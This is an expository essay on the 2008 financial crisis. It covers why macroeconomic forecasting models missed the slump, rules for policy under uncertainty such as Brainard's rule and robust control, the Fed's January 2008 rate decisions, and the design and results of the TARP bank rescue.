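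Fed staff had run into the same limit in August 2008, when they simulated "severe financial stress". They assumed a larger fall in house prices than actually occurred, yet simulated unemployment reached only 6.7%, 0.2 percentage points more than in their scenario for a typical recession.

FRB/US did worse in this test than the default models did in the mortgage tests. Lehman's analysts had estimated roughly the right losses for a given fall in house prices. With FRB/US, better inputs would have explained less than half of the rise in unemployment, so the model's structure was probably flawed as well. The test can't show how much of the remaining rise had financial causes. Some of it could reflect separate falls in demand and productivity, though Kohn and Sack note that the financial crisis may have caused those too.

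The staff knew about the problem and adjusted the model's results by judgment. In September 2008 they lowered forecast growth by 1.8 percentage points for 2008 but by only 0.2 points for 2009. They had recognized the damage but expected it to pass quickly.

Bernanke later looked for the part of the crisis that best predicted the economic decline. He used daily financial data to separate four parts: the loss of confidence in subprime mortgages, the run on short-term funding, the panic over securitized debt and the weakening of banks. Measures of the run and the panic predicted monthly economic data far better than measures of housing trouble did. This fits the failure of the Fed's FRB/US model, which included house prices but not runs. The finding also supports the case for the bank rescue, which Bernanke helped to lead, so he isn't a neutral judge. He accepts that household debt may also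 have mattered.

### Stable economies and identical people

In *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of the Economics Profession*, Colander, Goldberg and colleagues (2009) blame the standard models' basic assumptions. One is that an economy is stable unless something from outside disturbs it. In the three equations above, output always returns to normal once the shock has faded. Another is that a single "representative agent", whose expectations match the economist's own model, can stand for everybody, so the models can't represent a bank run, which involves many people.

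Colander and colleagues think economists had an ethical duty to tell the public about such limits. They recommend using several models at once, since nobody knows which is true.

The criticism of the representative agent applies more to DSGE models than to FRB/US, which had more than one kind of household and didn't require households to understand the whole economy. FRB/US still missed the slump, so making households more varied doesn't help much if a model has no banks that can fail.

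In *Macroeconomics after the Crisis* (2010), Ricardo Caballero argues that economists had confused precision about a model with precision about the world. His example is a number in DSGE models that describes how willing people are to postpone spending when interest rates rise. Economists estimate it carefully from the choices of individual households, then use it to explain the supply of savings to the whole economy. But much of that supply depends on Chinese officials and the rulers of Gulf states, whose decisions the estimate doesn't measure.

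He also doubts that adding banks and other realistic details will solve the problem. DSGE models usually assume that people understand the economy they live in, and this assumption becomes less believable as that economy becomes more complicated.

In November 2010 Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the European Central Bank, opened a conference with the speech *Reflections on the nature of monetary policy non-standard measures and finance theory*. "In the face of the crisis, we felt abandoned by conventional tools," he said. Central bankers had relied instead on judgment and on histories of earlier crises, which were most useful for showing them which mistakes to avoid. Trichet wanted to keep DSGE models but use other kinds alongside them, because he thought the real danger was relying on a single approach.

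### Two different failures

Caballero doesn't blame economists for failing to predict the crisis, because he considers severe crises almost unpredictable by definition. If people saw one coming, they would protect themselves and it would do less harm. Those who claim to have predicted a crisis seldom mention their earlier predictions that failed. This reasonably defends economists for not knowing when the crisis would happen, but it is a weaker excuse for overlooking the danger, since Caballero accepts that high leverage and short-term borrowing make a financial system fragile, and both were visible. In a later speech, *Models only get you so far*, Potter acknowledged that forecasters had numerous signals before 2008.

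In a 2010 speech and again in a 2018 paper, Bernanke argued that the crisis was more a failure of economic engineering and management than of economic science. Economists had understood financial panics since the nineteenth century, but regulators and firms had not seen that one could start in the new markets for short-term funding. When a bridge collapses, he writes, engineers should improve bridge design and inspection without rethinking basic physics. The Fed was one of the regulators, so his defense of economics also concedes that the Fed was partly at fault.

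Bernanke does not extend the defense to forecasts made after the panic had started. Those forecasts still underestimated the recession, and he thinks this does call for rethinking the standard models. The distinction is persuasive because the crisis was already under way by October 2008, so its unpredictability cannot excuse the forecasts made that month.

Caballero points out that economists had studied runs, fire sales and margin spirals before the crisis, and that this research guided the response to it. Most of the research dealt with one mechanism at a time and was not meant to forecast output. Bernanke had worked since the 1980s on the "financial accelerator", in which a downturn weakens borrowers' finances, lenders charge them more, and the higher cost of borrowing deepens the downturn.

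He gives several reasons why the main models left such things out. The United States had not had a major financial crisis since the Second World War, so a model could fit the data without one. A model of credit must also include at least two kinds of people, savers and borrowers, which makes the mathematics harder. The effects of credit were also difficult to measure. Firms with plenty of cash invest more, but this may only be because good prospects give them both more cash and more reasons to invest.

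### Adding a credit spread

Del Negro and colleagues tested whether the financial accelerator would have helped. They added it to the Smets–Wouters model, using only methods that economists had published before the crisis. In simplified form, the new equation is

spread = b + ζ · (leverage) + σ

The spread is the extra return that lenders require from businesses above the safe interest rate. It rises with the businesses' leverage, measured as a log deviation from its normal level, and with σ, a shock to how risky those businesses are. b is the random gap from the original model.

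A business with assets of 100 and 50 of its own money has leverage of 2. If its assets lose a tenth of their value, it has assets of 90 and 40 of its own money, so its leverage rises to 2.25. With ζ at an illustrative 0.05, the spread widens by about 0.6 percentage points. The business then invests less, which lowers the value of assets again.

The economists estimated the model with data up to the third quarter of 2008. When they added that autumn's jump in credit spreads, the model forecast a sharp contraction and inflation of around 1%. Both forecasts were broadly right. Inflation was the harder test because other economists had argued that models of this kind should have predicted falling prices.

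The timing limits what this result proves. Credit spreads jumped after Lehman had failed, when the economy had already been in recession for most of a year. The model used that jump to forecast a slump, but it didn't forecast the panic itself. Its banks pool their loans and charge enough to cover defaults, so they never fail and their depositors never run. Even so, a forecast of a deep recession would have been useful at the end of 2008, when officials were deciding how large a stimulus to propose.

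Hindsight also helped with the choice of model. The model's components were available in 2007, but forecasters had little reason to combine them. Bernanke cites later research by Del Negro, Schorfheide and Raiden Hasegawa, which found that a DSGE model with credit frictions forecasts better than one without them in periods of financial distress, and worse at other times. A forecaster choosing a model in 2006 by its recent record would probably have chosen the one without credit frictions.

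### Models and scenarios since the crisis

Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) reports that, after the recession, the New York Fed's DSGE model was about as accurate as private forecasters. Its forecasts of output growth were considerably better than the median forecasts of Fed policymakers. This is good evidence that such a model can forecast a slow recovery, but it doesn't test how the model would perform in a panic.

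FRB/US is still in use and still criticized. *Implications of household-level evidence for policy models* (Muellbauer, 2020) argues that FRB/US and similar models still fail to capture how credit and property prices amplified the crisis, or important parts of the recovery.

Trichet had hoped for more work on agent-based models, which simulate many households and firms that follow simple rules and react to each other. In 2022 the Bank of Canada published one for the Canadian economy, to use alongside its other models in forecasting. In such a model, interactions between firms and households can cause a slump without a large outside shock. No financial crisis on the scale of 2008 has yet tested whether this ability makes the model's warnings more reliable.

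Central banks have also used scenarios more, which describe what would happen under stated assumptions without claiming that those assumptions are the most likely. Bernanke recommended them in his 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting. Scenarios are useful when officials can't agree on probabilities, but they don't fix flaws in the model that turns the assumptions into estimates of output and jobs. The Fed's stress scenario of August 2008 used harsh assumptions but still produced a mild result.

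In April 2025, when US trade policy was changing from week to week, the Bank of Canada published two tariff scenarios instead of its usual central forecast. It resumed publishing a central forecast that October.

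## Choosing a policy when the model is in doubt

A central bank that doubts its model still has to decide how much to do. Suppose it wants to raise output by 2%. Each unit of policy, such as a one-point cut in interest rates, will raise output by either 0.5% or 1%, with equal probability. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing how many units to use, and these rules give different answers even in this simple case.

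### Four rules for one decision

The simplest rule is to treat the average potency as certain. The average of 0.5 and 1 is 0.75, so the dose is 2 / 0.75, or 2.67. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* points out that academic studies often assume policymakers behave this way. The rule makes sense when policymakers are unsure how much output needs to rise but know how strongly the policy works. If a central bank knew that each unit would raise output by 0.75%, but not whether output needed to rise by 1% or 3%, it would aim for 2% and again choose 2.67.

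Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that doubt about potency changes the answer. His rule minimizes the expected squared error, which counts one large miss as worse than two misses half the size. With a dose of x, the expected squared error is

½(0.5x − 2)² + ½(x − 2)² = 0.625x² − 3x + 4

This is smallest when x = 3 / 1.25, or 2.4. To see why the dose falls, write the same expression as

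(0.75x − 2)² + 0.0625x²

The first term is the square of the average miss, and the second is the spread of possible results, which grows with the dose. At 2.67 the average miss is zero, so cutting the dose slightly adds almost nothing to the first term but shrinks the second. The central bank accepts an average effect of only 1.8% to get a narrower range of outcomes. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument to a series of decisions and finds that policy should adjust gradually.

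A third rule ignores probabilities and makes the largest possible error as small as it can. A bigger dose reduces the shortfall if policy is weak but increases the overshoot if it is strong, so the best dose makes the two equal:

2 − 0.5x = x − 2, so x = 2.67

The worst-case dose matches the first rule's only because the odds are equal. If the central bank learned that policy was 90% likely to be strong, Brainard's dose would drop to about 2.05, but the worst-case dose would stay at 2.67.

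All three rules treat a shortfall and an overshoot of the same size as equally bad. If a squared shortfall costs four times as much as a squared overshoot, the expected cost is

½ · 4(2 − 0.5x)² + ½(x − 2)² = x² − 6x + 10

and the best dose is 3.

| Rule | Dose | Effect if policy is weak | Effect if policy is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the average potency as certain | 2.67 | 1.33% | 2.67% |
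| Brainard's rule | 2.4 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Smallest worst-case error | 2.67 | 1.33% | 2.67% |
| Shortfalls cost four times as much | 3 | 1.5% | 3% |

Doubt about potency is therefore a reason for caution, while fear of a collapse is a reason for force. In this example, the second reason outweighs the first once shortfalls are penalized more than twice as heavily as overshoots. The exact dose also depends on squaring the errors. If the penalty rose in proportion to the miss instead, penalizing shortfalls four times as heavily would raise the dose to 4, enough to reach the target even with weak policy.

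Officials rarely write down such a ratio. In *Monetary Policy in an Uncertain Economy*, the economist Martin Feldstein compares formal models and informal rules with a case-by-case approach, in which the central bank uses judgment to weigh the odds. He notes that this approach requires the bank to consider whether the risks are lopsided.

### Robust control and its critics

Brainard's rule requires policymakers to assign a probability to each possible strength of a policy's effect. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, on the Bank of England's website, points out that the rule also takes the structure of the model as given. The rule deals with what Knight called risk. It doesn't help if the central bank doesn't know which variables belong in the model or how long policy takes to work.

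Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed robust control for this harder problem. The policymaker starts with a benchmark model and imagines an opponent who replaces it with the most damaging alternative from a set of similar models. The policymaker then chooses the policy that does best against this opponent. The worst-case rule above is a simple case of this method in which the opponent chooses between only two potencies.

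The usual objection is that a robust policy depends on which worst cases the policymaker considers. In the example, the worst-case dose is 4 divided by the sum of the lowest and highest potencies. Reducing the lowest potency to 0.25 raises the dose from 2.67 to 3.2, while increasing only the highest potency to 2 lowers the dose to 1.6. A robust policy can therefore be more forceful or more cautious than an ordinary one, and someone who wants either result can get it by choosing which cases to add.

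Hansen and Sargent answer this partly by limiting the opponent to models that are hard to distinguish from the benchmark using past data. For financial crises, this limit rules out few models, because models with and without bank runs fit the calm postwar data about equally well.

The economist Christopher Sims objected that people who always prepare for the worst can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. This is a strong reason not to make worst-case thinking a general standard of good judgment, but a weaker objection to using it to describe how frightened investors behave.

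### Worst cases that can't all happen

Caballero and Kurlat (2008), in *Flight to Quality and Bailouts*, use "flight to quality" to mean a rush out of assets that investors think are risky and into safe ones. As of October 9, 2008, they thought the United States had been in one since mid-2007, and that each peak had been worse than the last.

Caballero and Krishnamurthy (2008), in *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode*, explain how Knightian uncertainty can cause a rush to safe assets and why a public promise might stop it. They were thinking of earlier panics, including the one in 1998 after Russia's default. One of their examples is an investment bank whose trading desks share their spare cash.

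In a simplified version, two desks have $15 million each. There is a 20% chance that at least one of them will suddenly need cash, and a 10% chance that both will, one after the other. Both desks know these odds, and in normal times each thinks it is equally likely to be first or second. Suppose doubling a desk's cash halves the value of an extra dollar to it, and cash nobody needs is worth nothing. The best plan is to divide the $30 million in proportion to the odds, with $20 million for the first desk in trouble and $10 million for the second.

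After an unfamiliar shock, neither desk trusts its estimate of how likely it is to need cash first or second. The average desk has a 10% chance of needing cash first and a 5% chance of needing it second, but each desk now fears that its own chances are both 7.5%. It prepares for that case by refusing to lend. A desk that needs cash then has only $15 million instead of $20 million, while the other desk's $15 million may sit unused.

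Either desk's fear could be correct, but they can't both be, because together they imply a 15% chance that a second desk will need cash, and everybody knows the chance is 10%. Caballero and Krishnamurthy call this a collective bias. The central bank can correct it without having better information than the desks. Either desk would go back to the $20 million and $10 million split if asked to choose for both.

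Suppose the central bank promises $6 million to the second desk in trouble. Each desk still wants the same amount whether it gets into trouble first or second, but they can now have $18 million each by sharing. The table compares this with promising $6 million to the first desk.

| $ million | Private cash for the first desk | Public cash for the first desk | Private cash for the second desk | Public cash for the second desk |
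|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Promise to the second desk | 15 + 3 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Promise to the first desk | 12 | 6 | 18 | 0 |

The promise to the second desk frees $3 million of private money for the more likely emergency, although the central bank pays only if both desks get into trouble. With a promise to the first desk, the central bank is twice as likely to have to pay, and the desks move $3 million of their own cash toward the rarer emergency, for which they already overprepare. This is a form of moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else will bear the loss. Caballero and Krishnamurthy conclude that a central bank should pledge its money to the most extreme event first and work back toward milder ones only if it has money left.

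The promise works only if the desks believe it. Once they have shared their cash, the central bank may be tempted to break the promise, because it has already produced much of its benefit. The promise also adds little when cash is plentiful or the trouble is familiar. The hedge fund Amaranth lost heavily in 2006 with little effect on the markets, which Caballero and Krishnamurthy attribute partly to what investors had learned from Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.

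Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model probably understates moral hazard. The desks in it can't change their chances of getting into trouble, whereas a real bank that expects a rescue can borrow more or hold riskier assets. They mention a related danger, that firms may affect how much uncertainty they face. They recommend making firms' positions known before a crisis, which would reduce the fear without promising money.

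The case for intervening also depends on what the central bank is trying to maximize. The desks' hoarding is already the best choice if only their peace of mind counts, but the central bank can improve on it if the cash they end up with counts at all. Caballero and Krishnamurthy judge policy by the eventual results alone, which seems reasonable for a central bank responsible for the whole economy.

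### Insurance in January 2008

The Federal Reserve had to choose between acting cautiously and acting forcefully on January 9, 2008, when Ben Bernanke held an unscheduled call with its interest-rate committee. It had cut its main rate by one percentage point since September, to 4.25%. According to the transcript, the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on January 9, 2008* (2008), Bernanke thought the cuts might have roughly offset the damage from housing and tighter credit, but he didn't think they provided any "insurance" against something worse.

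Bernanke put the chance of a recession that year at 50% or more. He could accept an ordinary recession, but he feared this one would weaken the banks, which would then lend less and deepen it. The 21 largest banking groups had announced $75 billion of write-downs, and had raised or planned to raise only $50 billion of new capital. They might also have to take back $250 billion to $300 billion of assets from vehicles they had set up outside their balance sheets. Bankers had told him that their lending plans assumed no recession, and one said there was no "Plan B."

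The staff forecast nothing so severe, expecting unemployment to reach 5.3% at the end of 2009. Bernanke preferred to think of the economy as having two states, growth and recession, and behaving differently in each. He said US unemployment had never on record risen by 0.6 percentage points without a recession and a much larger rise following. It had just risen by 0.3 points in one month.

Frederic Mishkin argued that the standard "linear quadratic" framework led to the wrong policy in these conditions. "Linear" means a shock twice as large does twice the damage, and "quadratic" means the central bank minimizes squared errors. Brainard's dose of 2.4 rests on the same two assumptions. If a small shortfall could set off a banking crisis, the example with damaging shortfalls is a better guide. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, saw "more risk to us now in gradualism than in force."

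Others worried about inflation. The staff had just raised its forecast of inflation for 2008 from 2.0% to 2.4%, mostly because of oil prices. Bernanke and Mishkin replied that the Fed could cut sharply and then reverse the cuts once the economy stabilized. Thomas Hoenig, head of the Kansas City Fed, doubted that the Fed would do so. He said officials would be as unsure about a recovery when it began as they now were about the downturn, so they would wait too long. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed agreed that the Fed had a poor record of reversing cuts.

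The most important disagreement on the call was about whether the Fed would quickly reverse a rate cut that proved too large. If it would, cutting too much would do little harm compared with cutting too little, which favored a larger cut. If the Fed would be slow to reverse it, cutting too much would do more harm, and the case for a large cut would be weaker. Better estimates of how strongly interest rates affect the economy wouldn't have settled the question, because it concerned the Fed's own future behavior.

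The committee left rates alone that day, partly because several members thought a surprise cut would look like panic. It approved one after another call on January 21, and the next morning the Federal Reserve (2008) announced the cut of 0.75 percentage points, to 3.5%. Hoenig voted in favor, and William Poole of the St. Louis Fed cast the only vote against, because he saw no need to act a week before the scheduled meeting.

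At that meeting the committee cut the rate by another half point, to 3%, bringing its cuts to 1.25 points in what Investment Executive described as an eight-day period. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008) report that some participants feared an "adverse feedback loop" between tighter credit and weaker spending. Some members also thought it might be appropriate to reverse the cuts quickly once the outlook improved.

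Unemployment eventually reached 10%, so Bernanke and Geithner's view looks better in hindsight. One bad outcome doesn't prove they judged the odds correctly in January, but their worry about the banks was specific and turned out to be right.

The rate cuts were still limited insurance. A lower rate makes borrowing cheaper whether or not a crisis comes, but it doesn't assure a lender that a troubled bank will repay. Kevin Warsh, another Fed governor, said on the call that any policy would in effect be restrictive if markets didn't turn lower rates into credit. Caballero and Krishnamurthy's reasoning implies that a promise covering the extreme event would have done more to calm investors. Governments didn't make such promises on a large scale until the guarantees of that autumn.

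### When caution is the wrong rule

Ten years later, in *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (2018), Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, compared Brainard's rule to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine when unsure of its strength. But he said that doing too little sometimes does more harm than doing too much, for example when there is a threat of a severe event such as a financial crisis or a long period with interest rates stuck near zero. In that case, "We will do whatever it takes" is likely to work better than a promise of cautious steps, he said.

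Powell's other case is when people begin to doubt that inflation will return to its usual level. A weak response can then make them expect even higher inflation, and that expectation itself pushes prices up.

Both dangers came up in January 2008. A threatened crisis required large rate cuts, while a loss of confidence about inflation would have required the Fed to hold or raise rates. The evidence favored cutting because market measures of long-term expected inflation had fallen since early November, although a household survey had shown a small rise. If the market measures had also been rising, the committee could not have used Powell's exceptions to decide which danger to put first.

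Powell also described a case in which waiting worked. In 1996, unemployment was low enough that economists expected inflation to rise, and many Fed officials wanted to raise rates. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, suspected that faster productivity growth had made the old estimates wrong. He repeatedly persuaded the committee to wait one more meeting for clearer signs of inflation, and inflation fell. Expectations of inflation were steady by then, so the Fed could probably have corrected a mistake without much harm. In the 1970s, by contrast, the Fed had trusted equally uncertain estimates while expected inflation was rising.

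Powell found useful advice in the research on uncertainty but no explicit recipe. He cited simulations by Fed staff in which no single, simple approach worked well across a broad range of plausible conditions. At the time, he was taking the cautious approach, raising rates gradually in a strong economy.

Central banks have used both kinds of reasoning more recently. In the spring of 2025, when new US tariffs could raise both prices and unemployment, Powell said the Fed could wait for greater clarity before changing rates. That September, with hiring much weaker, he described a quarter-point reduction as a "risk management cut." The European Central Bank's June 2025 strategy statement endorsed "appropriately forceful or persistent" action against large and lasting departures from its inflation target in either direction.

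## The bank rescue of autumn 2008

In the week Lehman failed, the US Treasury decided to buy up to $700 billion of troubled mortgage assets. A month later it was buying shares in banks instead, and it never held the auctions it had planned for the assets. Phillip Swagel, who was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, describes this change in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) and admits that readers will find his account defensive.

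### Two prices for one security

Treasury staff had listed their options in March 2008, after the collapse of Bear Stearns. They could buy troubled assets, insure them, put capital into banks or refinance mortgages on a huge scale. They thought Congress was unlikely to approve any of these until the crisis was obvious. Their forecasts gave no better warning than the Fed's. In February they had predicted unemployment of 6.5% or more by the end of the year if financial trouble got worse than expected, and their linear models could not produce anything much worse. Unemployment reached 7.2% in December and was still rising.

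Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary (no relation to the hedge fund manager John Paulson), asked congressional leaders for the money on September 18. Two days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. A longer version became law and created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP.

Bernanke explained the theory at a U.S. Senate hearing on September 23. He asked the senators to think of each mortgage security as having two prices. The fire-sale price is what it would fetch in a quick sale that day. The hold-to-maturity price is what the income from it will eventually be worth. Accounting rules made banks value many assets close to the fire-sale price, which reduced their capital and set off a loss spiral. If the Treasury paid something close to the hold-to-maturity price, banks could use that price to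 value their remaining assets, and private investors might be willing to supply capital again.

Suppose a security would fetch 50 today but will eventually pay 80. If a bank has written it down to 50 and sells it to the Treasury for 75, the bank gains 25 of capital and the Treasury can still expect a profit. Another bank that holds the same security can then value it higher without selling it. But if the security is really worth only 50, the Treasury must either pay 50, which adds no capital, or overpay.

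The plan therefore depended on how much of the fall in prices was due to panic. The eventual losses suggest that this varied between securities. AAA mortgage securities lost so little in the end that Bernanke's fire-sale and hold-to-maturity prices for them must have been far apart, but mortgage CDOs lost so much that their low prices were much closer to what they were worth.

Some banks wanted permission to use their own estimates of hold-to-maturity prices. Bernanke opposed this because investors would have had to trust the banks' figures. He hoped auctions would reveal the prices instead, but he told the senators, "We do not know exactly what the best design is."

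### Why the auctions took so long

In a reverse auction, sellers compete by offering lower prices. If the Treasury wants $40 million of a security and three banks each offer $20 million, at 60, 65 and 70 cents on the dollar, it buys from the two lowest bidders. This works well when everyone is selling the same thing, but there were thousands of different mortgage securities, many with only a few owners. If the Treasury had bought many kinds in one auction, banks would have offered the ones they knew were worst. Academic experts helped the Treasury design a way to compare different securities, but Swagel accepts that this method could only reduce the problem.

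Congress made the task harder by requiring sellers to hand over warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price. If a security is worth $10 and the warrants that come with it are worth $2, the seller will ask for $12. But warrants on a strong bank and a weak one are worth different amounts, so the Treasury could no longer directly compare two banks' offers for identical securities. The law also stopped the Treasury from paying more for a security than the seller had paid. Hedge funds therefore had no reason to buy securities cheaply from banks and resell them to the government, which would have taken the securities off the banks' balance sheets.

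The auctions were nearly ready by late October. The Treasury might have bought a few hundred million dollars of securities at the first one, in early December, and perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion a month at later ones. Its staff thought the program had to spend at least $200 billion to make a difference, which would have taken 20 to 40 months at that pace.

Some officials also worried that low auction prices would make other firms look insolvent. Swagel thought the Treasury could handle this by buying a larger share of each security, which would push up its price. But one of the plan's main purposes was to provide evidence of what the securities were worth, and a price that the Treasury could raise this way is poor evidence.

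### Buying assets or adding capital

Many academic economists wanted the government to put capital into the banks directly. A bank with assets of 100 and equity of 2 shows why. In both cases below, the government spends 10.

| | Assets | Debt | Equity | Equity as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 98 | 2 | 2% |
| The bank sells 10 of assets at a fair price and repays debt | 90 | 88 | 2 | 2.2% |
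| The bank receives 10 of new equity and holds it as cash | 110 | 98 | 12 | 10.9% |

Selling assets at book value leaves the bank's equity unchanged. To reach 10.9% by buying assets, the government would have to pay 10 for assets worth about 1.2.

Swagel replied that the Treasury could add capital without overpaying, because announcing the program had raised prices, so even a correct price would be higher than banks could have got before. His argument follows from Bernanke's two prices and is sound as far as it goes. But the capital added would have depended on a price gap that nobody could measure, whereas $10 of new equity adds $10 of capital whatever the mortgages are worth.

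Swagel's stronger defense is political. He thinks a request to buy parts of banks would have won no votes from House Republicans, and that Democrats would not have passed such an unpopular bill alone. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who commented on the account, objected that Swagel excuses every choice by calling it the only feasible one. He wrote that the Treasury had six months between the collapses of Bear Stearns and Lehman but produced only three pages of draft legislation. Nobody can test Swagel's prediction about the votes, but the House rejected even the plan to buy assets in its first vote, on September 29.

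### The change of course

The S&P 500 fell by almost 9% on the day of that vote. Over two days at the end of September, six European governments stepped in to save financial firms. Congress passed an amended bill on October 3, but markets kept getting worse, and the Dow Jones index of US shares lost 18% in the following week. Paulson, testifying to Congress with Bernanke and Bair, said that by then buying assets "would not be effective enough, quickly enough."

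The law was broad enough to let the Treasury buy shares. Treasury staff had been working on a plan to match private investments, but in early October there were hardly any to match. Between October 9 and October 13, they drew up terms for the government to invest alone. On October 13, the heads of the nine largest US banks, which held almost half of the country's bank deposits, came to the Treasury and accepted a combined $125 billion.

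A bank could sell the Treasury preferred shares worth up to 3% of its risk-weighted assets. These shares paid a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders got anything, at 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, and carried almost no voting rights. The Treasury also received warrants to buy ordinary shares. Warren Buffett had obtained 10% a year when he invested in Goldman Sachs that September, so the government was charging well below the market price.

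Swagel explains that the government had no legal power to force capital on a bank, so it had to offer terms that banks would be unwise to refuse. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, countered in the discussion of the paper that Paulson had in practice forced some banks to take the money, under the pretext of sparing the others embarrassment.

Paulson gave up on asset purchases at a meeting on October 26 and announced the decision on November 12. He had set aside $250 billion of the first $350 billion of TARP money for bank capital. The New York Fed estimated that banks might need up to $100 billion beyond that in a moderate recession, and much more in a severe one. He preferred to keep the rest for unforeseen emergencies. Within two weeks of the announcement, Citigroup needed another $20 billion.

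Providing capital to banks suited officials who had stopped trusting valuations, because they could do it without knowing what any particular mortgage security was worth. They still had to judge how much capital was enough and which banks were worth saving, and the terms set in October gave them little information about either.

### The British plan

Britain had announced its own plan on October 8. It offered banks up to £50 billion of capital, guarantees for about £250 billion of new debt, and more short-term lending from the Bank of England. A large bank could use the guarantees only if it raised enough capital from the government or private investors. On October 13 the government said it would put £37 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and into Lloyds TSB and HBOS, which were merging. Barclays raised money from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi to avoid state ownership.

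| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that took capital | The nine largest together, then hundreds of others | Large banks that did not raise enough privately |
| Yearly payment on preferred shares | 5%, then 9% after five years | 12% |
| Government control | Almost no votes | A majority of RBS and a large stake in Lloyds |
| Dividends on ordinary shares | Allowed, but not increased | Stopped until the bank had repaid the preferred shares |

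The American terms hid which banks were weak, but they also subsidized strong banks and let all the banks keep paying out cash that they might later need. Mishkin, who had by then left the Fed, criticized the lack of conditions, arguing that a bank with a lot of debt has a reason to pass new capital on to its shareholders and managers. The British terms gave banks a strong incentive to raise money elsewhere, but they also revealed to investors which banks could not. The guarantee of new bank debt made revealing this safer than it would have been a month earlier.

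The British government eventually put £45.5 billion into RBS and had lost about £10 billion of it by the time it sold its last shares in 2025, but it made a small profit on Lloyds. Results like these depend mostly on how bad the banks' loans were, so they are a poor test of the two designs.

### Guarantees

Governments also guaranteed debts directly, the kind of promise that Caballero and Krishnamurthy had recommended as protection against extreme events. After the run on the Reserve Primary Fund, investors withdrew a net $200 billion from US money market funds in two weeks. On September 19 the Treasury offered to guarantee the funds for a fee. The Fed also financed purchases of the funds' commercial paper so that they would not have to sell it in a hurry. Banks complained that the guarantee put them at a disadvantage in competing for savings, and Swagel considers the complaint reasonable.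 He writes that nearly everything the Treasury did had a side effect it had not fully foreseen.

On October 14 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, began to guarantee new bank debt. No official liked blanket guarantees, but these could stop a run before anyone had worked out which banks were sound.

The US guarantees earned more in fees than they lost. The money fund program collected about $1.2 billion in fees and paid no claims. The FDIC's debt guarantee covered almost $350 billion at its peak, earned about $10 billion in fees and lost about $150 million. Ireland guaranteed most of the debts of its main banks at the end of September 2008, but the banks were later found to have enormous losses on property loans. Rescuing them cost about €64 billion and helped push the country into an international bailout in 2010. A guarantee costs a government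 little if it ends a panic at banks that can eventually pay their debts, but the government has to give it before it knows whether they can.

In November 2008 the US government also agreed to share losses on $306 billion of Citigroup's assets. Swagel points out that selling insurance too cheaply is much the same as overpaying for assets. Suppose an asset will pay either 100 or 40, with equal odds, so it is worth 70. A free guarantee that it will pay at least 80 costs the government 40 half the time, or 20 on average. Buying the asset for 90 would also give away 20. Voters find the guarantee harder to understand, which Swagel regards as a political advantage. Zingales called such arrangements tricks that gave Congress good reason to distrust the Treasury.

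### Gains, costs and lending

In *Paulson's Gift*, Veronesi and Zingales (2008) estimated the value of the October measures from changes in the market value of the largest banks' shares and debt. Their December 2008 draft put the gain at $109 billion and the cost to taxpayers at $112 billion to $135 billion, which meant the plan had created no value. The version published in 2010 put the gain at $130 billion and the cost at $21 billion to $44 billion, a net benefit of $86 billion to $109 billion. They attributed this benefit to a lower risk of bankruptcy, which destroys part of a bank's value. The cost estimate fell by $91 billion between the two versions, enough to reverse the conclusion, so neither should be treated as precise.

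Most of the gain went to the banks' creditors. It came largely from the FDIC guarantee, but the government announced the capital and the guarantee together, so researchers can't cleanly separate their effects using market prices. Nor can they tell from those prices what would have happened to the rest of the economy without a rescue.

The Treasury eventually invested about $205 billion in 707 institutions through the main capital program and received about $227 billion back. TARP as a whole paid out about $443 billion and cost taxpayers about $31 billion, close to the amount spent on helping homeowners, which the Treasury never expected to get back.

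The Treasury's profit does not prove that it paid a fair price. In February 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had set up to monitor the program, estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for shares and warrants worth about $176 billion. Private investors would have demanded a higher return for the risk that taxpayers took, and the risk happened to pay off. The Fed's lending and the other guarantees also helped the banks repay.

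Politicians had hoped that banks would lend the money out. Li (2013), in *TARP Funds Distribution and Bank Loan Supply*, estimated that banks used about a third of it for new loans and kept the rest to strengthen their balance sheets. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, compared banks that the government approved for capital with banks it turned down, and found no significant increase in how much the approved banks lent. But the approved banks shifted towards riskier borrowers and securities, mostly within the same regulatory class, so their risk-weighted capital ratios looked better while their assets became riskier.

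Black and Hazelwood (2013), in *The Effect of TARP on Bank Risk-Taking*, found that large banks with government capital made riskier loans than similar banks without it, while small banks that received it made safer loans. One explanation is that large banks expected another rescue if they got into trouble. The evidence for more lending is mixed, but slower lending was not necessarily a failure, because Paulson had switched to capital injections to help banks survive their losses.

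### Did the rescue plan cause the panic?

John Taylor, a Stanford economist and former Treasury official, blames much of the panic on the government. In *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses*, Taylor (2009) measured stress as the gap between Libor and the overnight index swap (OIS) rate. Libor was the rate at which large banks reported they could borrow from each other without collateral. The OIS rate reflects what investors expect the Fed's overnight rate to average over the same period. The gap is mostly the extra charge for default risk and scarce cash.

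For three-month loans, the gap was about 0.1 percentage points until August 9, 2007, and then stayed mostly between 0.5 and 1 for a year. It rose only a little on the Monday that Lehman filed for bankruptcy, and fell slightly the next day as the government rescued AIG. The long climb to about 3.5 percentage points began after September 23, when Paulson and Bernanke defended their brief proposal in the Senate.

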